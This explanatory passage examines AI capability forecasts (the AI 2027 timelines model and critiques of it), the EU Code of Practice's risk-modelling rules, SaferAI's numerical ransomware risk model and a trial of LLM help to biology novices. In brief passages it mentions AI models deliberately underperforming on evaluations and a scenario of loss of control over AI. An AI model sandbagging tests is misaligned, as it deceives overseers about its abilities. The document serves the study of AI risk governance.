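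In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic led the work on the accompanying timelines model. The model estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do all the coding that the company's best engineers do, but faster and more cheaply.

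One of its two main methods extended METR's trend at 80% reliability. The inputs were the horizon at the time (about 15 minutes), the horizon a superhuman coder would need, the current doubling time, and the chance that later doublings would be faster. The forecasters also allowed for the difference between benchmark tasks and real engineering, and for AI systems speeding up research. They entered most of these as ranges based on judgement. A program then drew thousands of combinations of values and calculated a date for the superhuman coder's arrival from each. The other method started from the date when AI systems would master a set of research problems and added time for the abilities they would still lack.

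The output was a distribution of dates, with central estimates around 2027 and 2028 and a long tail of later ones.

The most important assumption concerned accelerating growth. In a large share of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *D* months, all the doublings together take

*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = *D* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*D*

So the horizon becomes infinite after 10*D* months, or 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. All three curves in the next table start at 15 minutes.

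| Time since start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 49 min | 1.6 h | 1.9 h |
| 24 months | 2.7 h | 10 h | 38 h |
| 36 months | 8.8 h | 64 h | 9,900 h |
| 45 months | 22 h | 256 h | Infinite |

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system able to do everything human experts can would by definition have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If such a system ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. Moving from one-year to two-year projects also plausibly takes fewer new skills than moving from one-hour to two-hour ones. These arguments support acceleration at some point, but not a start in 2025 or a rate of 10% per doubling.

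### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025, a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the timelines model after working through its code.

One objection was that the accelerating curve largely determines the forecast before any data are used. The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on *D*, not on what AI systems can do at the start. If the starting horizon were 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would delay a one-month horizon by almost 27 months. On the accelerating curve, the delay is less than 8 months, from 28 months after the start to 36, so even a large overestimate of the AI systems of 2025 would barely change the forecast.

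titotal also ran the curve backwards, compared it with METR's earlier measurements, and argued that it fitted them poorly. The forecasters had chosen its parameters by judgement, without fitting them to that history. A good fit would not have proved much, since several curves can pass through the same dozen points, but a bad one is a reason to doubt the model or at least to explain the mismatch.

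The last objection was that a graph the forecasters had published to illustrate accelerating growth did not show the curve in their code. This is a failure of documentation more than of forecasting, but it matters to anyone who wants to check the forecast later. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a reader took a value of 4 hours at the end of 2025 from one graph of the accelerating forecast. The accelerating curve in the table above gives about 65 minutes for the same date. Someone grading the forecast would judge it quite differently depending on which figure they used.

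Lifland replied within days. He accepted several specific criticisms and corrected the model, but defended both the possibility of accelerating growth and the use of judgement in forecasts when data are scarce. His defence of judgement has merit, because a constant doubling time is also an assumption, and choosing it simply because it is familiar still involves judgement. However, this does not resolve the criticism about the starting horizon, which concerns a property of the equation.

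In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that simulates AI research itself. In the new model, computing power, human researchers and AI labour produce better AI systems, which then contribute to the research. The forecasters still use METR's horizon to estimate how much progress is needed before AI can automate coding. Acceleration now comes partly from AI doing research, which people can study separately, and not only from a rule that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. The new model's forecast for the automation of coding was several years later than the old one's. The new model also has many more parameters, and the data for estimating them have not grown as fast.

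### The grades so far

In February 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule. If the same ratio held throughout, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029.

The authors deserve credit for publishing an unfavorable grade, but they chose both the measures and the way of combining them. The result also depends heavily on the date. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest system METR had measured by the end of 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the 4 hours that the forum reader had taken from the graph. The reader had written that he could not see how a system with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year, and none did. But Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early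 2026, as 4 hours. By that measure, the forecast that had looked badly wrong at the end of 2025 was only a few months late. The March correction, which lengthened 80% horizons, accounts for some of the increase.

A study that METR published on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research, is more favourable to the scenario. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of this speed-up to AI. In his commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi puts the speed-up several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. He notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so cautious forecasters have made the opposite error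 of predicting too little progress.

The cause of the acceleration remains disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot examine all of METR's evidence, because Anthropic had parts of the report redacted.

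Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, the study would support only part of the original model. A one-time acceleration by a factor of 1.9 would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about 3.7 months, and it might then stay there. The curve reaches infinity only if each later doubling is shorter than the one before, and one year of data from one company cannot show that.

Naam grades the forecast against ordinary work inside AI companies and finds that the original scenario overestimated the length of tasks by a factor of more than 100. He also says OpenAI's actual horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. Zvi and Naam can both be right, because an AI system that fails at many half-hour tasks can still speed up research considerably if it is cheap, fast and supervised by someone who catches its mistakes. A grader therefore has to decide in advance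 whether the forecast was about benchmarks, unsupervised work or the pace of research.

### What an early grade can show

After one year, the accelerating curve in the table predicts a horizon of 115 minutes, and the curve with a constant 4.5-month doubling time predicts 95. METR's interval for a single system often extends a factor of two in each direction, so the two curves could not be distinguished by measuring that year's best system. By the third year, they differ by a factor of about 150. Checking forecasts after one year can therefore rule out one whose pace is wrong from the beginning, such as one that starts with a doubling every two months, but it provides almost no evidence about the acceleration that produces the dramatic dates.

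Waiting may not solve the problem, because the measurements get worse as the horizons get longer. In the second year, the two curves predict horizons of 38 and 10 hours at 80% reliability. At 50% reliability, both horizons would be much longer and would exceed the 16 hours at which METR considered its version 1.1 suite unreliable. METR would need to prepare long tasks and measure how long humans take to complete them before AI systems could do them.

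A forecast expressed as probabilities is even harder to grade. Suppose one model gives a 20% chance that a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2026, and another gives 5%. If none exists by then, the evidence favours the second model by 95 to 80, a factor of only 1.2. Someone who initially thought either model equally likely to be the better one would now give the second a 54% chance.

A scenario may contain dozens of predictions about coding scores, revenue and research speed, but if AI progress is slower than expected, most of them will be wrong together. Grading them all therefore provides evidence closer to that of a few observations than of dozens, as with the repeated test conversations in the first section.

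Backtesting gives forecasters more data to test a model on without waiting for new results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits METR's trend only to AI systems released before coding agents became widely used, then compares the prediction with systems measured later. The paper presents this as a check on how well the earlier trend matched later results, and says that it "cannot validate the future path". Forecasters can also unintentionally bias a backtest through what they know about later results. Someone who builds a model in 2026 using only data up to 2023 already knows that progress sped up in 2024, and may include acceleration for that reason.

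The AI Futures Project could avoid this by registering forecasts before the results exist, as OpenAI's researchers did with their replays. The record would need the code, the exact curve, the benchmark version, the rule for handling cheating and the date of each prediction. The most useful prediction to register would be the length of each successive doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the fifth takes 3.0 months and all five take 18.4 months, compared with 22.5 months if the doubling time stays constant. METR could detect this difference of about four months only if its tasks stayed comparable throughout.

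## Risk models under the EU Code of Practice

Forecasts such as those built on METR's time horizon predict what AI systems will be able to do. A company needs a risk model to estimate how much harm could follow. The model sets out the steps from an AI system's abilities to a harm and assigns them a number or rating. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, makes risk modelling part of the decision to release an AI system.

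The relevant part of the Code is its safety and security chapter, which covers only the most capable general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In the Code, "model" means the AI product itself, so a "model evaluation" is a test of the system under assessment and a "Model Report" describes that system. The Code's term for a model used to assess safety is "risk model".

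Companies that provide general-purpose AI in the EU must comply with the AI Act, and they can show that they do by using the voluntary Code or in their own way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act's obligations for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

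OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said it would not sign. The European Commission (2025) publishes the list of signatories.

### What signatories must estimate

Signatories must always consider four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control over the AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they write scenarios, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Seven of the Code's measures concern the models and estimates used to make that decision.

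| Measure | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Estimates of when it will have an AI model above the highest risk tier reached so far, with assumptions and uncertainties |
| 3.3 | A risk model based on the scenarios, using methods that are at least state of the art |
| 3.4 | An estimate of the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words |
| 4.1 | Criteria for accepting a risk, with a safety margin |
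| 7.2 | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| 7.3 | The results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, and the results of all relevant evaluations with at least five random samples from each |
| 7.6 | An updated report when something materially undermines the justification, and every six months for its most capable AI models, with some exceptions |

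Measure 7.2 is similar to NASA's requirement to record a model's permissible uses. For example, if a company accepts a risk because its AI has no internet access, it should state that this justification no longer holds once a customer connects the AI to the internet.

Measure 3.4 is weaker because it accepts a rating such as "moderate". If a company rates the risk of cyberattacks as moderate and criminals then use its AI to cause €2 billion of damage, nobody can tell whether the rating was wrong. An estimated probability of 1% to 5% a year could at least be compared with what happens across several companies over several years.

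The safety margin in Measure 4.1 must take into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a company's earlier estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 3, the company should accept a risk only if the risk would still be acceptable at three times the estimate. OpenAI has a record of how accurate its forecasts of everyday misbehaviour were, but no company has such a record for attacks that have never happened, so the size of the margin for the gravest risks depends on judgement.

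The timeline estimates in Measure 1.1 will produce a record sooner, because a company can compare each estimate with the date it reaches the next tier. The Code does not explicitly require this comparison, but a good time to make it would be when signatories reassess their risk management, which they must do at least every 12 months.

### Rigour for evaluations only

Appendix 3 of the Code requires companies to conduct evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

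- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws of method that could undermine them. A company can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs, measures of agreement between human raters, and safeguards against test data leaking into training.
- External validity means that the results are a suitable proxy for the AI's behaviour outside the test.
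- Reproducibility means that the same data, methods, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them.

Companies must also try to elicit the AI's full abilities, at least as well as the criminals in the scenario could. They must guard against the AI deliberately underperforming and give qualified evaluators enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Independent external evaluators must also test the AI, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

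Under the Code, a company may show external validity by documenting the test environment, including how diverse it is and how it differs from the real world. The Code does not require the company to compare the test result with referent data from real use.

None of these rules explicitly applies to the risk model. The Code defines high rigour as the quality standard for model evaluations, and it lists risk modelling as a separate activity. Risk models and risk estimates only have to be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A method meets this standard by comparison with other methods, without its results having to be checked against real outcomes. An unvalidated risk model for biological attacks can therefore be state of the art if nobody has validated one.

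An evaluation is often just one input to a risk model. A company could carefully measure how often its AI finds a security flaw, then multiply the result by a guess about how many criminals would use it. The Code's rules on rigour would cover the measurement but not the guess.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the reports, could still object to a careless risk model, because the Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose and requires companies to justify in detail why they accept a risk. Companies must also test their safeguards more thoroughly when the decision depends more on them, much as the FDA asks for more evidence when a model has more influence. A similar rule would suit risk models well, but the Code has only a general principle that scrutiny should be in proportion to the risk.

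### A ransomware attack in numbers

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to quantify the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. It follows the steps in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025): choosing a scenario, estimating the harm without AI, estimating how AI would change each factor, and combining the results by simulation.

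Their fullest example concerns skilled criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A group breaks in, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. The expected harm per year is

number of groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success has nine uncertain steps. Each figure assumes that the previous step worked, and the attack fails if any step fails.

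| Step | Best guess without AI | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a program exposed to the internet | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
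| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

The product of the best guesses is 6.4%. Murray and colleagues estimate that ten such groups exist and that each attempts 200 attacks a year. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't, $165,000 in ransom. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million, they calculate

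10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to estimate how AI changes these factors. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws that companies had paid researchers to report. For each factor, an expert estimates what the value would be if criminals had full access to an AI that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

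Some of these links are plausible. An AI that can exploit the flaws in BountyBench should help a criminal break into a company through similar flaws. Other links are very weak. Cybench is the indicator for the share of victims who pay, because it includes cryptography tasks and strong encryption might put more pressure on victims. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for ransom negotiations.

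Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts took part. For each factor and difficulty level, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their estimates. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, the full set is 50 estimates per expert.

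Because this was so much work, the experts covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer as five different simulated experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated ones. Simulated experts need validating for the same reason AI judges do, and agreement with nine people would show only that they imitate opinion well.

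A program then combines the estimates by picking one expert, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplying the values. It repeats this process 100,000 times. The table gives the results for the simulated experts in the ransomware scenario.

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual harm, AI at the level of the best systems of 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1,749 million |
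| Annual harm, AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2,910 million |

The most likely value almost doubles between the two levels of AI, but the ranges overlap almost completely. The earlier figure of $102 million can't be compared directly with the $103 million for the AI of 2025, because the earlier figure multiplies single best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. The small difference between them therefore doesn't show that the AI of 2025 added nothing. When Murray and colleagues compared averages from the simulations, they found that AI increased the harm in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

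In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the harm appeared to fall with 2025 AI. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder the attackers. But Murray and colleagues traced part of the fall to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetric than those for the case without AI. These ranges left out some of the most damaging outcomes, which lowered the average harm.

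### The data behind each link

Murray and colleagues publish the reasoning for every number in the no-AI ransomware scenario, so a reader can check which numbers are supported by referent data.

| Link | Available data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Counts of active ransomware brands, and records from a police operation against one of them | The share of criminals who work in ten-person groups, which the model assumes to be about a third |
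| Attempts per group | Lists of victims that criminals claim | Failed attempts |
| Success at each step | Surveys of companies' defences, such as how many use a second login factor | Measured success rates |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% according to two firms that follow ransomware payments, but at least 56% in a survey | An explanation of the gap |
| Recovery cost | A survey of 5,000 security managers in 14 countries, and its successor a year later | Costs of typical attacks, since the survey asked about the most significant one |
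| Effect of AI on any of these | Expert opinion | Everything else |

The last row is the most important. Murray and colleagues write that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors.

The other rows have problems too. The number of attempts, for example, may count a whole group's attacks as one person's. From past cases, Murray and colleagues take a figure of about three or four successful attacks a year, assume that one attempt in ten succeeds, and get about 35 attempts. They apply this to each person, so a ten-person group makes 350. But much of the evidence counts victims per "affiliate", which they define elsewhere as the whole group. If three or four is the figure for a group, the group makes only 35 attempts. Their final estimate of 200 relies more on how many attacks ten people could manage, but 35 is below even their lower limit of 75.

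They also make one comparison with real totals. In the model, each group collects $2.1 million in ransom a year. If the roughly 3,000 people they assume to be in this business all earned as much per head as these groups, criminals would collect about $600 million a year. A firm that analyses cryptocurrency payments puts the true total for 2024 at $813 million. This is encouraging, but errors in the model could cancel each other out. The comparison also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage, and does not test anything about AI.

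Insurers and companies that respond to attacks have better data because they see many incidents that never become public. Murray and colleagues suggest that future models could use more privileged data. Even so, successful attacks are easier to count than failed ones, which a company may never notice.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose a risk model multiplies four factors and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so each factor contributes an error of up to ln 3. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the usual rule is to add their squares and take the square root:

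√(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 ln 3 = ln 9

The result is then uncertain by a factor of 9. If all the errors go in the same direction, they add up to 4 ln 3 = ln 81, a factor of 81. An estimate of $100 million means a value between $11 million and $900 million in the first case, and between about $1.2 million and $8.1 billion in the second.

The same calculation can be applied to the simulated experts' ranges for the AI of 2025.

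| Factor | 5th to 95th percentile | Uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3.7 to 58 | 3.9 |
| Attempts per group | 71 to 588 | 2.9 |
| Probability of success | 0.44% to 15% | 5.9 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million to $1.84 million | 2.6 |

If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 14. This roughly matches the published range of $9 million to $1,749 million, which extends by a factor of 14 on either side of its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If all the errors moved together, the factor would be about 170.

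The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the estimates share some causes of error. Experts estimated ten factors, and five of those estimates depend on BountyBench: those for breaking in, running code, gaining administrator rights, the number of groups and the number of attempts. If solving BountyBench tasks is weak evidence of being able to attack real companies, all five are probably too high. Drawing one expert at a time preserves the differences between optimists and pessimists, but it cannot reveal an error that all the experts make.

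Dividing an attack into more steps improves the risk estimate only when the separate steps are easier to measure than the whole. Replacing one probability that is uncertain by a factor of 3 with four that are each uncertain by a factor of 3 makes the estimate worse. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, expresses the hope that the separate steps will be easier to measure, and expects experiments to replace much of the expert opinion over time.

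### Testing one link in a laboratory

A risk model for biological attacks might include the probability that a person with little training can make a virus, with and without help from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use only ordinary online resources, while the other could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any biology. They received goals, such as keeping a culture of human cells alive, and had to work out which methods and materials to use.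 Together, the tasks model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged the results without knowing each participant's group, and the researchers registered the main outcome in advance.

That outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, copying and assembling DNA, and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would reliably detect an increase only if AI at least roughly tripled the success rate.

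Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

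The pooled estimate, which took eight weeks of work with 153 people, leaves one link in a risk model uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. A model that multiplied four links measured this well would be uncertain by a factor of 3.5 if the errors were independent and about 12.5 if they were fully correlated. That would be much better than factors of 9 and 81, but each link would need its own trial.

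The trial also shows why benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such measurements. Hong and colleagues chose the AI models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the best models outscore experts on some of these benchmarks. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. An expert who knew only the benchmark scores could easily have expected a much larger effect.

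The result applies only to novices who work alone for eight weeks with the AI of mid-2025. It is not evidence that newer AI would be equally unhelpful, and a trained biologist might benefit more or less. Producing a virus in a laboratory is also just one step towards an attack. The Code counts such a trial as a model evaluation and requires it to meet the standard of high rigour, but doesn't require the risk model that uses the result to meet that standard.

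### What companies disclose

Companies' published safety frameworks mostly rely on thresholds for what an AI can do. If an evaluation shows that the AI has reached a threshold, the company adds certain safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that this approach does not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. The Code partly follows this approach, because its risk tiers must refer to capabilities and may include risk estimates. But it also requires a separate estimate of probability and severity for every risk.

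In July 2025, most companies were far from meeting these demands. Assessments cited by CSET found that almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk. In one review, fewer than half reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and even those tests seemed to lack validity. These findings predate the Code and describe the practices it was meant to change.

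Later reports contain more numbers, at least about behaviour, such as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5. Under Measure 7.3, a company would also have to explain its assumptions about how people will use the AI and describe the results of its risk modelling. A forecast of harassment per 100,000 replies estimates the AI's behaviour, and a further model would be needed to connect that behaviour to harm.

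STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, sets out what a company should disclose about its evaluations, starting with those for chemical and biological risks, so that outsiders can judge how rigorous they were. It overlaps with Measure 7.3 of the Code, which requires companies to describe how they ran and scored each evaluation and how the results compare with human performance. STREAM does not cover the further steps needed to estimate a number of victims from a test score.

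The public may see little of what the Code requires. Companies give their full reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They don't have to publish one for an AI that is no riskier than one already assessed. CSET criticises this for greatly reducing outside scrutiny. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as which step of a biological attack AI makes easiest, but secrecy is harder to justify for the structure of a risk model, the source of each number and the size of its uncertainty. Murray and colleagues published a detailed sample attack with estimates for each step, so outsiders can find mistakes in it.

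### Do numbers without outcome data help?

Murray and colleagues argue that even very uncertain numbers are useful because experts can use them to find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may mean very different things. If one thinks there are 10 groups and the other thinks there are 100, they can look for data on the number of groups. Numbers can also be used to estimate what a safeguard would achieve. In the ransomware model, halving the average ransom would reduce the damage per attack by only 10%, because most of the cost is recovery, so better backups look more promising than tougher negotiation.

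They also point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved over decades from describing risks in words to estimating them in numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses expert opinion to estimate the risks of power plants. This precedent supports estimating AI risks before the data are complete, but engineers can test many parts of a nuclear plant, such as pumps and valves, and record how often they fail. The nearest equivalent for an AI-assisted attack would be a large collection of trials like that of Hong and colleagues, and the AI would have changed before most of them were finished.

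The argument against numerical risk estimates is that people can trust a number more than its evidence justifies. The experts in SaferAI's study had little evidence beyond benchmark tasks and their own experience. One gave an estimate that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Once a program has averaged such answers over 100,000 draws, a manager who sees only the result cannot detect them.

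A company could also choose the figure that suits it. Suppose it decides that the most harm it can accept from this kind of attack is $500 million a year. The most likely value, $103 million, is well below that limit, but the 95th percentile, $1,749 million, is more than three times the limit. The Code requires a safety margin that considers uncertainty, but it does not specify which figure to use. A rating of "moderate" would hide this choice even more, so publishing the whole range is a better remedy than avoiding numbers.

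Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and set priorities. Such comparisons are safer when an error affects both sides equally, for instance when all the scenarios assume the same unrestricted access to AI, but are unsafe when it affects only one side. The apparent fall in harm from espionage came partly from a change in the shape of the estimated ranges, and a government that set priorities using that comparison would have moved resources away from espionage for no good reason.

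Risk estimates are most likely to mislead when they multiply a guess about AI by a guess about criminals and report only the product. They are more informative when they show each guess separately and at least some can be tested. For example, SaferAI's model implies that without AI each ten-person group succeeds about 13 times a year. Police records on the next group arrested could show whether that figure is close. If it is not, the estimate of what AI adds would also need revising.
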